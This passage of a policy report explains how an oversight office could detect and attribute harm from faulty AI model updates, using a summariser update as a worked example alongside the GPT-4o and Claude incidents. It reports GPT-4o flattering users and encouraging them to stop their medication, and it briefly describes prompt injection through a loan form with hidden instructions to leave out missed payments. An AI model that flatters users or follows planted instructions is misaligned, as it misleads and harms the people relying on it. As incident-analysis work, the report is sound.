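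Duplicate reports can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the patient and the hospital both report each harm on the same day, so 2 harms produce the usual 4 reports. The average number of reports is unchanged, but a threshold of 8 would produce a false alarm about every 19 months instead of every 320 years. The office would have to match duplicates before counting reports.

The delay in the table also starts only when the additional reports start arriving. A lender may take weeks to discover that it refused someone wrongly, and its staff may take longer to file a report. Most of the delay would probably occur before the CUSUM had any data.

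### Comparing one model with the others

A CUSUM needs a baseline, and a rise in reports above it may only mean that more people are using the model. Drug safety researchers have the same problem, because they often don't know how many people take a drug. They can avoid it by comparing the share of reports that mention a given side effect across drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis. If 10% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% for all other drugs, the drug deserves a closer look, however many people take it.

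Suppose that the central office also receives reports about other companies' summarisers, and that each report says what kind of error occurred:

| | Reversed meaning | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated model | 250 | 110 | 360 |
| All other models | 250 | 2,750 | 3,000 |

Reversed meanings make up 69% of the reports about the updated model and 8.3% of the reports about the other models. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, or about 8.3. Under a common rule of thumb in drug safety, a ratio of 2 or more counts as a signal if there are at least three cases and a statistical test suggests the difference isn't due to chance.

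The method works only if somebody records the kind of error, and it can miss two problems that matter for AI. If an update tripled every kind of error, each kind's share of the reports would stay the same, and so would the ratio. If all the leading models reversed meanings equally often, the ratio would be about 1, however many people they harmed. A CUSUM would detect the first problem, but it would detect the second only if the errors had recently become more common.

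### A test that runs after every report

Anyone who repeats an ordinary statistical test after each new report will eventually get a false alarm, even if nothing is wrong. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the entire time it runs. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, applies such tests to a database of individual complaints to find groups that a system harms more than others.

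The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses or is subject to the system. Suppose young men are 10% of the people who received a vaccine but file 25% of the reports of a side effect, so their over-representation is 2.5. The investigator chooses a limit, β, and the test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the over-representation exceeds β.

Over-representation could mean that the group suffers more harm, or only that its members are more likely to report harm. Dai and colleagues separate the two with an assumption. Let *b* be the most that a group's ratio of reports to harms could exceed the average ratio. If the group is over-represented by at least β, then

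relative risk ≥ β/*b*

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for everyone. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. The reports can't reveal *b*, so the investigator has to estimate it from other evidence or guess.

Dai and colleagues tried several versions of the test, and the most useful overall works like a series of bets. A program starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each report, bets part of its money that the report will come from the group being tested. The odds are set so that the program has no expected profit if the group is within the limit. If its money grows enormously, the group is probably over the limit. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups to 10%, the program raises an alarm for a group only after multiplying its money by 290.

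Dai and colleagues first applied the tests to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β = 2, the betting test flagged myocarditis in men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and in boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. A faster test, whose guarantee against false alarms is only approximate, flagged it in the young men on 22 February, after 34 reports. Researchers confirmed the pattern only later, in studies with more data. But Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for, whereas in early 2021 somebody would first have had to notice myocarditis in individual patients.

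The second application was harder. It used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders, and simulated complaints from people the lenders had refused. The aim was to find which of 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, were often refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the average results of the betting test when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain.

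| Limit (β) | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the group identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 |

Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.8 meant waiting for about 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low limit and raising it later, which their method allows without causing more false alarms.

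They also simulated an unlikely situation in which applicants with the *worst* finances complained most. The betting test still found groups with a high relative risk, about 1.65 when β was 1.2. But one group's ratio of complaints to harms was 2.7 times the average, so even a limit of 1.8 would have guaranteed a relative risk of only 0.67. The test performed much better than its guarantee, but investigators could not have known this without the full data.

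### Adapting the test to AI models

Dai and colleagues built the test for demographic groups. Adapting it to customers of one AI model means treating organisations that use a particular version as the "group" and comparing them with organisations that use any AI summariser.

If 6,000 organisations use AI summarisers, the 1,200 with the updated model are 20% of them. This example assumes that summarisers normally cause one harm per organisation per month and that one harm in ten is reported. After the update, the 1,200 organisations send 360 of the 840 monthly reports, or 43%, so they are over-represented by a factor of about 2.1.

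That is less than 3, even though their harms tripled, because the updated model's harms also raise the average the test compares them with. The choice of limit therefore matters. If the office were watching 50 models and accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm, the betting test would need at least 170 reports with β = 1.5, which would take about six days. With β = 2, it would need about 3,700 reports, which would take more than four months.

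A large market share makes this problem worse. If the updated model had 60% of the market, tripling its harms would make its users over-represented by a factor of only 1.36. If it had the whole market, there would be no other users to compare them with. The test is therefore least sensitive for the most widely used models, whose faults can harm the most people. A CUSUM doesn't have this weakness, because it compares a model with its own past.

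The basic test also assumes that a group's share of reports is constant, but an update changes it overnight. Suppose the office had run the simplest version of the test, which just counts the group's reports, with β = 1.5 for a year before the update. The model's users would have sent about 1,440 of 7,200 reports, or 720 fewer than the limit allows. At the new rate, the count would take about 200 days to make up that gap, even without a margin of error. The office could avoid the delay by starting a new test whenever a developer releases a new version, but only if it knows when that happens.

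The value of *b* is also hard to guess for AI models. One model might be popular with hospitals that record every complaint, and another with small lenders that record almost none. If the first model's users report harms at twice the average rate, an alarm at β = 1.5 shows only that the relative risk is at least 0.75, which is not evidence of a fault.

### When reporting changes but harm does not

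Under-reporting does limited damage to these methods if the share of harms that people report stays stable. If people always report one harm in ten, three times as many reports mean three times as many harms. Mengesha and colleagues use the same argument to support comparing trends instead of totals.

A *change* in reporting is more dangerous. If a newspaper article about AI errors led people to report three harms in ten instead of one, the office would receive 360 reports instead of 120 without any fault in the model. The CUSUM would raise an alarm as quickly as if the harms themselves had tripled. News coverage can also multiply the records of a single harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database built from news reports for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025 and found 77 matches, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general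 articles.

Publicity can also lead to a quick repair. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model about a week after releasing it. Users had posted many examples on social media of the model flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* suggests that likes and reposts worked as a crude way of adding up complaints, but notes that this works only for problems people enjoy sharing. A benefits payment that arrives two weeks late, for example, is unlikely to go viral.

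To check whether publicity caused a rise, the office could sort reports by the date of the harm instead of the date of the report. A faulty update would produce harms that begin soon after its release, while a newspaper article would also prompt people to report older ones. Sidhu and colleagues' template allows this because it records separately when the incident started and when someone detected it. The office could also compare the kinds of error reported. General publicity should increase reports of every kind, although an article about dropped negations would increase reports of those in particular. Records of how often staff edit summaries would also help, because they don't depend on anyone deciding to complain.

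Reporting can also fall as harm rises. The invented update improves the summaries in most respects, so staff may trust them more and check them less carefully. More of the dropped negations would then reach patients, and fewer people would notice them. If harms tripled while the share that people report fell from one in ten to one in thirty, the office would still receive its usual 120 reports a month, and none of these methods would detect the fault.

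### Watching many models at once

A central office would have to monitor every model in wide use, often in several versions. With a CUSUM threshold of 4, the office would get a false alarm for one model every 2.7 years. If it monitored 500 versions, each with the same number of reports, it would get a false alarm about every two days. Raising the threshold to 8 would reduce false alarms to about one every eight months and delay detection of the faulty update by only about a day.

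Sequential tests can also handle many groups at once. Dai and colleagues divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm equally among all the groups, so that testing more groups doesn't increase the total. Each group then needs more evidence, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Testing 300,000 combinations of version, sector and type of error instead of 50 models would require only about 2.4 times as many reports to detect the same degree of over-representation. But most of those combinations would have hardly any reports, so the office might wait years for enough evidence about a rare one.

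A shortage of investigators' time could limit detection before the statistics do. Someone has to examine each alarm, and people who see too many false ones stop taking them seriously. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations set limits for false alarms and missed incidents, record both, and recalibrate their alarms after every major update. They would let organisations suppress some alerts to reduce the load, but not alerts about severe harm or new kinds of anomaly. An alert about the faulty summariser would concern minor harm and an error that the summariser had always made occasionally, so it could easily be among the first alerts staff suppressed.

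## Confirming that the model is the cause

If the central office's staff follow up an alert about the summariser, at first they know only that reports have risen from 120 a month to 360. The developer's update could be the cause, but so could a vendor's change to its patient-record software, or a cloud company damaging files on their way to the model. To find the cause, an investigator can compare organisations that use the updated model with others, check when the harm began, try to reproduce the error, and restore the old version.

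### Users against non-users

In the month after the update, reports from the 6,000 organisations that use AI summarisers look like this:

| | Organisations | Reports | Reports per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated model | 1,200 | 360 | 0.3 |
| Other models | 4,800 | 480 | 0.1 |

Dividing 0.3 by 0.1 gives a rate ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 3.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

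A difference between the two sets of customers, such as a habit of reporting more, could still explain the result. The investigator can check by calculating the same ratio for the month before the update. In the example, that ratio was 1. If the updated model's customers had always reported twice as much as everyone else, the ratio would have been 2 before the update and 6 after, and dividing 6 by 2 would again give 3. Dividing the later ratio by the earlier one removes the effect of any difference that stays constant, such as sicker patients, but not of one that appears in the same month as the update.

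The comparison also requires knowing who uses the model, and many hospitals don't know whether they do, because the model is built into another company's product. Random mistakes in sorting organisations make a real fault look smaller than it is. Suppose the true rates are 3 harms per organisation among users of the updated model and 1 among users of other models. If one in five organisations in each group belongs in the other, the measured rates would be 2.6 and 1.4, and the ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.9.

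### Would it have happened anyway?

After a single accident, investigators usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that they could not answer this for individual interactions in two of their test cases, psychological harm to chatbot users and the Grok deepfakes. In the first case, a distressed person might have got worse even without the chatbot. The deepfakes are a less convincing example, because Grok made each image and the only doubt is whether the user would otherwise have made it with another tool.

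The patient who restarted her tablets is more like the chatbot users. The old version also dropped a "not" occasionally, and she might have misunderstood her doctor anyway, so nobody can be certain that the update made her ill. The answer for the whole population is much clearer. The update added 2,400 of the month's 3,600 harms, or two thirds. For a rate ratio *RR*, the added share is

(*RR* − 1)/*RR*

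If nothing distinguishes the patient's case from the others, two thirds is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that the update caused it. Strictly speaking, two thirds is a minimum, because the update improved the model in most respects and so may also have prevented some harms. If it prevented 200, it must have caused 2,600 to produce a net rise of 2,400, and the chance is 72%.

Evidence about the particular case can make this estimate more precise. Suppose the investigator runs the patient's own record through each version 1,000 times, and the new version drops the "not" 30 times while the old one drops it once. The ratio for that sentence is 30, which raises the chance that the update caused the error to about 97%.

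"Without the AI" is ambiguous as well. Compared with the old version, the update causes two extra harms per organisation per month. But a hospital with no AI would need clerks to write the summaries, and if their mistakes caused four harms a month, even the faulty model would be an improvement. An investigator deciding whether to withdraw the update should compare it with whatever would replace it.

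The difficulty with single cases also affects the order of steps in a response plan. In the escalation framework that Gomez and colleagues tested, the assessor first decides whether AI was a causal factor and only later looks for related incidents. If she applied the first step strictly, she would discard the patient's report before looking for the related reports that could show the cause. The framework allows for different levels of confidence at that step, so she could let a doubtful case through, but she would have to do that for almost every minor harm.

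### Matching the dates

An update can't have caused harm that happened before it, so timing can sometimes rule an update out. But a match in timing is weaker evidence of cause than it looks. If a developer updates its model once a month, about 10% of all days fall within three days after an update. A hospital might also depend on four other suppliers that each release a monthly update. If all five schedules are unrelated, a rise in harm that none of these updates caused still has a 41% chance of starting within three days after one of them.

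Staggered updates give much better evidence. Suppose 900 of the 1,200 organisations received the new version on day 4, and the other 300, which had kept the old version, switched three weeks later. If harm tripled in each group when that group switched, a newspaper article or a flu season is very unlikely to be the reason. The investigator needs to know when each organisation switched, and often only the developer or a vendor has those dates.

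### Reproducing the error

Reproducing a failure on demand is convincing evidence that the model caused it, but rare failures are hard to reproduce. If the new version makes a harmful error in one document out of 2,000, a test on 1,000 random documents has a 61% chance of finding nothing. The investigator would need to test about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Documents from complaints are a better place to start, provided the investigator also runs them through the old version, because some of them may simply be hard for either version to summarise.

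The investigator also needs to recreate the conditions in which the error occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information that developers and deployers should keep for this purpose: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of any tools it used. The paper is about AI agents, but a summariser also has parts around the model that can go wrong. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer adds to every request. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations (Ezell et al., 2025). An investigator who tested the same weights without that prompt would probably have found nothing wrong.

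### Rolling back as an experiment

If harm falls when the developer restores the old version, the update was probably the cause. In the example, the office would again sort reports by the date of the harm. It would expect about 28 reports of harm from the week after the old version is restored if the update was the cause, and 84 if it wasn't.

Other things may change in the same week, so a more careful test would restore the old version in half the organisations, chosen at random. The office would expect about 14 reports from that half and 42 from the rest. But 600 organisations would keep the faulty version for another week, causing about 280 extra harms. That is hard to justify when the other evidence is already strong.

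Harm can also continue after a rollback even though the update caused it. After CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, technicians had to repair many computers by hand (Forno, 2024, *Massive IT outage spotlights major vulnerabilities in the global information ecosystem*). Withdrawing the update could not restart a computer that had already crashed. Similarly, a wrong sentence that a hospital has copied into a patient's permanent record could go on causing harm after the model is rolled back.

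### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used a rollback in this way on the GPT-4o update that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophantic model also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The whole episode took five days:

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
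|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | finished the release and started monitoring early use |
| Sunday 27 April | concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares them with people on the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

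In principle, an A/B test is one of the best ways to compare users with non-users, because the developer can choose at random who gets the update. This one failed because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns, and people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up. A similar test of the invented summariser could miss the dropped negations if it asked staff how much they liked the summaries.

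OpenAI knew when the behaviour had changed, but outsiders had less information. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what was different. A clinic that noticed odd advice that weekend would have struggled to connect it to a new version.

OpenAI rolled back the model before anyone understood the fault. By 2 May, it had only an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Ezell and colleagues cite this as a case in which the cause was not obvious even to the developer. But responders only had to know which version was responsible, and could investigate which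 training change caused the fault after restoring the old version.

OpenAI didn't publish figures on how often the model was sycophantic before, during and after the update, so outsiders can't calculate a rate ratio. The evidence is still strong, because the change in behaviour was conspicuous and began with the release.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

A few months later, Anthropic had a problem that was much harder to trace. Users began to complain in early August that its Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It started an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

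The first fault was a routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of text. The incident log, quoted by Willison (2025) on 9 September, dates the error from 5 August to 4 September. It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and worsened from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. The second fault was a wrong server setting that corrupted some output. The third was in a shortcut for picking the most likely next words.

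Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had identified the root causes and taken measures against each, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company closed the incident on 17 September. The routing error had therefore lasted a month, and nobody was investigating it for about the first three weeks.

The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Such faults are also hard to see in any overall measure when they affect few requests. If a fault reaches 1% of requests and makes errors ten times as likely in those, the overall error rate rises by only 9%. Anthropic also says that its privacy and security controls made the reports harder to investigate, because they restrict engineers. These controls are sensible, and a hospital would insist on them, but they make it harder to find the conversations that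 went wrong.

The fault in picking words was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually isolated the fault in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic, which was using Google's chips, sent the code to the Google engineers responsible for that software and replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

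These faults were in the servers, so the same Claude weights could produce both good and bad answers. An investigator looking for a new version of the model would have found none that matched the dates, and restoring older weights on the same servers might not have helped. Anthropic supplies Claude through its own service, Amazon and Google, on three kinds of hardware, so two hospitals using the same version could have had different results. A useful comparison would have separated customers by server and hardware as well as by model.

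The complaints also had three causes at once. If the engineers had repaired only the routing error, complaints would have fallen but not stopped, and the engineers might have concluded that they had misidentified the cause. An assessor who groups harms by root cause would need three composites, even though users experienced one long period of bad answers.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large organisations in the United States lost important computer systems within six days. The table combines the chronology in *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) with the causes reported in *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (Waldvogel, 2026) and *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026).

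| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook email, in more than 70 countries | Microsoft had just brought new servers online |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | communications, which grounded all US flights for more than four hours | new fibre-optic cables flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | online banking, with delays at several other big banks | a software bug |
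| 16 November | United Airlines | departures, for about 90 minutes | a technical issue unrelated to security |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, the App Store and other services | an internal update |

A classified network at the National Security Agency also went down on 17 November. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over the weekend after the ground stop.

Many people suspected a cyberattack. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, both denied it. Clayton told Congress on 18 November that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, as Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*, reports. None of the affected organisations blamed hackers either. (Hackers did plant code on about 150 websites that Monday through a marketing company the sites had in common.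 The sites all stayed up.)

Suspicion then turned to AI because the FAA had expanded an AI tool for managing air traffic a few days before the ground stop. According to Segal, in *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that the tool was connected to the core radar and tracking systems. On 2 December, Duffy told Congress that his department had to watch its contractors more closely (AP, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*, 2026). His testimony fits a botched installation better than a fault in an AI model.

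The more serious theory is that AI played an indirect role. AI tools had been finding security flaws in software much faster than before, so companies were rushing out patches, and some of the patches broke things. The cybersecurity firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive told Reuters that companies often install emergency patches in core systems within hours and without full testing.

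The evidence for this theory came in gradually. The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had blamed AI-driven patches when they spoke to Congress. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), rated that claim misleading because it rested on three anonymous sources and contradicted public statements by the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. The criticism of the sourcing was fair, but JPMorgan's "software bug" does not contradict the theory, since a patch can easily introduce a bug. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that, the same day, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the NSA and banking outages. Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026) reports that on 24 November the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed the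 banks' recent glitches to patching in response to AI. He is well placed to know about his own bank, though the trouble on 16 November started at JPMorgan.

Officials and most experts now agree that this was not a coordinated attack. Patching is the leading explanation for many of the outages, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* said on 3 December only that it "appears" to be the cause. Patching could plausibly explain the outages at the banks and the NSA, but it doesn't fit the causes given so far for those at the FAA (cables) and Microsoft (new servers). Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything, and that is still true of the technical details.

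### Did the outages share a cause?

Rubio insisted that each outage had a different cause, while Warner blamed the speed at which AI was changing cybersecurity. Both could be right, because two banks could rush to install different patches in response to the same surge of newly discovered flaws, and each patch could break a different system for a different reason. The pressure to patch quickly would help explain why the failures came close together, but it is not a single fault that an engineer could repair. Trouble at JPMorgan set off delays at other banks, so those delays could have happened without a shared software fault.

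The usual tests don't help much here. Almost every large organisation was patching, which left few non-users to compare, and with 1,200 flaws addressed in a month, nearly any outage would have come soon after a patch. Nobody has published a comparison of failure rates between organisations that patched quickly and those that waited.

The outages may also have coincided by chance. If an average of two organisations a week had outages of this size, independently of each other, six or more would have them in the same week about once in 60 weeks. The true average may be lower, which would make such a week rarer, but people also notice clusters after the fact, and once an outage has made the news, journalists report the next one more prominently.

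None of the evidence suggests that one AI model malfunctioned in many places. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages* (Tangermann, 2026) explains the role of patches accurately, but a responder who read only the headline might look for a model to switch off, and switching one off would not have restored any bank accounts.

### Mistaking something else for a model fault

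The simplest mistake is to blame the model with the most reports, when it may just have the most customers. People may also name the best-known chatbot when they don't know which one they used, which would inflate its report count further.

Models from competing developers can fail together because they rely on the same supplier. Coinlive describes how ChatGPT and Claude both stopped working on 18 November 2025 after a routine configuration change went wrong at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects much of the web's traffic. When competing models stop at once, the network or the cloud is a more likely cause than a weakness the models share. A hospital whose main and backup models failed in the same minute could have mistaken the outage for such a weakness. Wrong answers are harder to interpret than outages, because separate models do share some errors.

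An attacker could also produce the same failure in many places. Ezell and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the AI follows them. If a fraudster circulated a loan form with hidden instructions to leave missed payments out of the summary, lenders using different models might all make the same error. Rolling back one of the models would have little effect, and the evidence would be in the forms.

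To separate a model from other software that its customers share, the investigator can look for organisations that use one but not the other. Suppose many of the hospitals buy the same patient-record product. The expected number of harms per hospital per month depends on where the fault lies:

| The hospital has | Fault in the model | Fault in the record product | Fault only when combined |
|---|---|---|---|
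| the product and the updated model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| the product and another model | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| other software and the updated model | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is the same in every column, so an investigator who visits only hospitals with both can't tell the explanations apart. In the invented example, the lenders settle much of the question because their harms also tripled, even though they don't use patient-record software.

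### How certain to be before acting

These tests can take weeks, and the faulty update causes about 560 extra harms a week. There is no single level of proof that an official should wait for, because it depends on what the measure would cost if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the update is the cause, *C* the cost of a temporary measure, and *H* the harm the measure would prevent if the update is the cause. Acting is better than waiting when

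*p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose a week on the old version would do as much damage as 56 minor harms, because mistakes that the update had corrected would return. A rollback is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the update is the cause. But if the developer no longer runs the old version, hospitals might have to switch off the summariser and have staff read whole files. If that did as much damage as 420 minor harms, the official should be at least 75% sure that the update is the cause before acting.

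Even weak evidence can justify the less disruptive measure. Suppose the official initially sees a 5% chance that the update is the cause, then learns that harm rose within three days of its release. That timing is about ten times as likely if the update is the cause as if it is not, so the probability rises to about 34%. This would justify a rollback, but before switching the summariser off she should wait for the comparison with users of other models, which needs only the reports she already has and a reliable list of who uses which model.

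Some steps take so little effort that almost any suspicion justifies them. Reuters reports that after the trouble at JPMorgan, US banking regulators contacted lenders to check that the problems were contained and did not come from a cyberattack. For the summariser, the equivalent would be asking deployers to check every sentence that contains a "not" and asking the developer to stop moving customers to the new version.

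Removing a security patch, however, reopens the flaw it was meant to close. If patches did cause the bank outages, withdrawing them all as a precaution could have done far more harm than a morning without online banking. Before withdrawing a particular patch, an official would need good evidence that it was at fault, and some other protection while it was off.

Officials should also set a date for reviewing any temporary measure. A rollback removes the harm that made the investigation urgent, and if the rollback was a mistake, hospitals will keep using a worse model until someone reviews the decision.

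## Adding up unlike harms and setting a threshold

Once an investigator has traced the extra harms to the faulty update, officials know which harms to count together. They still have to decide how to add a day's illness to a refused loan, and how large the total must be to justify emergency measures. This limit on the total harm from a group of incidents is called a cumulative threshold. California's SB 53 does not provide a model for one, because its limits apply to a single incident.

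### What to count

A cumulative threshold can be based on people, money, a share of a population, sectors, speed of growth, or some combination. The table applies one version of each to the invented example, with limits chosen only for illustration. It assumes that the 1,200 organisations summarise 7.2 million documents a month, each about a different person, and that nobody is harmed more than once.

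| What the rule counts | Limit | After one month | If the fault lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 2,400: no | 28,800: yes |
| Money lost | $100 million | $800,000: no | $9.6 million: no |
| Share of the people in the documents | 0.1% | 0.03%: no | 0.4% or 0.03%: unclear |
| Sectors affected | 3 | 3: yes | 3: yes |
| Growth | harm doubles within a month | harm tripled: yes | steady since the first month: no |
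| Combination | any two of the above | yes | yes |

The share of people harmed after a year is unclear because it depends on whether the same people come back every month. If the same 7.2 million do, the 28,800 harms affect 0.4% of them. If every month brings new people, the share stays at 0.03%.

A rule that only requires harm in three sectors would be met in a normal month, because the model's everyday errors reach all three and one trivial harm in each is enough. A minimum for each sector would help. If the rule required at least 500 harms a month in every sector, a normal month with 400 in each would not meet it, but an update that caused 800 extra harms in each would.

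The growth test catches the update quickly, but by the second month harm is high and steady, so an official who missed the first alarm would not get another. The test is also too sensitive to small numbers, since a rise from one harm to two is a doubling. A headcount, by contrast, misses a fault that harms half the patients with a rare disease if only 3,000 people have it, which is a good reason to include a population share in the rule as well.

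Combination rules differ in how much they let one kind of evidence make up for another. DORA requires a firm's IT incident to cross two of six thresholds. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, is more flexible when it decides which malicious activity deserves attention. One criterion may be enough if the impact is direct and significant. Otherwise, several weaker ones may count together.

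The University of Cambridge's *UIS CSIMP Quick Reference Determining Cyber Security Crisis Thresholds* uses a checklist in which staff tick the statements that apply and add up their scores. A total above 7 suggests a crisis, and one below 5 suggests an ordinary incident, which leaves the totals in between to judgement. This is sensible, because one extra tick shouldn't settle whether a university is in crisis. But whoever set the scores has already decided how much each kind of harm matters, and staff who only add them up may not notice.

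### Counting harm that hasn't happened yet

The headcount rule in the table gives opposite answers after one month and after a year. An official who waits for 10,000 confirmed victims will act in the fifth month. She could instead estimate how many there will be by the time someone fixes the fault. If *H* is the harm so far, *r* the harm per month and *d* the number of months until a likely fix, the projected total is

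*H* + *rd*

At the end of the first month, *H* and *r* are both 2,400. If the official expects a fix in two months, the projected total is 7,200, which is below the limit. If she expects it in four months, the total is 12,000, which is above it.

Gomez and colleagues warn that rules requiring confirmed harm may trigger a response too late. They propose immediate triggers for a few dangers, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights or expert-level help with a biological weapon. A dropped "not" is far less serious than these dangers, so for minor harms the official would have to rely on a projection.

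The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, offers a precedent. In 2025, an attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped the carmaker's production for five weeks from 1 September. According to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), the CMC put the cost at £1.9 billion in October but did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, so its estimate included losses still to come. BusinessCloud gives the range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending on how quickly JLR could restore its operations.

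The date of the summariser's fix could be much less certain than that. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the developer withdraws the update within a week and a 20% chance that a dispute keeps it in use for another year. The expected total is about 8,600 harms, which is below the limit, but there is a 20% chance of 31,200. A plan has to specify whether officials should use the expected total or a plausible bad case, so that they can't choose whichever gives the answer they want.

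A projected total can also be large when emergency measures would not reduce it. If the fix will take six months without an emergency declaration and one month with it, the declaration prevents 12,000 harms. If the fix will take six months either way, the declaration prevents none, even though the projected total is the same.

### Converting harms to a common unit

Public health researchers add up unlike illnesses with the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one lost year of healthy life. They give each condition a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), and calculate

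DALYs = years lost to early death + (cases × weight × duration in years)

If a day of feeling ill has a weight of 0.05, the 800 patients the update makes sick each month together lose 800 × 0.05 × 1/365, or about 0.11 DALYs. One death that shortens a person's life by 40 years is 40 DALYs, as much as the update's minor illnesses would add up to in about 30 years.

A small risk of death therefore adds far more to the total than the minor illnesses do. If one in 10,000 of the extra harms were such a death, deaths from the update would add an average of 9.6 DALYs a month, almost 90 times as many as the illnesses. An assessor using DALYs should put most of her effort into finding out how often a dropped "not" does serious damage, even if 99.99% of the reports describe something trivial.

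DALYs don't cover a refused loan or a late payment. To add these to the illnesses, someone has to set a price on a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the month's illnesses count for about $11,000, compared with $800,000 in financial losses, so they hardly affect the total. That price also makes a $500 loss as bad as 36 days of illness, which most patients would probably think absurd. A different price would change how much the illnesses count relative to the financial losses, and data about the update can't show which price is right.

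Violations of rights are even harder to add up. If the summariser wrongly records that a claimant lives with a partner and somebody later corrects the file, she may lose no money, but the office has still treated her unfairly. Unless a scheme gives that unfairness some weight, it counts the error as harmless, and whoever sets the weight has to decide how many wrong records are as bad as a day in bed.

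The final total also hides who was harmed. With the weights above, one death and 292,000 people feeling ill for a day both come to 40 DALYs, so a responder who saw only the total could not tell whether the situation called for medical help or a software fix.

### Scoring across categories

A plan could avoid common weights by rating each kind of harm separately and counting how many are serious. On the MIT scale, for example, it could treat level 3 in three categories as equivalent to level 4 in one. This rule would catch the imaginary fault that killed 40 people, which reached level 3 in three categories but did not meet the ordinary severity test. It would probably also have caught the Grok deepfakes, which reached level 3 in several categories. It would miss the faulty update, which reaches only level 2, and only for financial loss.

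The rule needs categories that don't overlap. Otherwise, a burst pipe in a data centre might count as property damage, infrastructure damage and financial loss, and so be scored three times.
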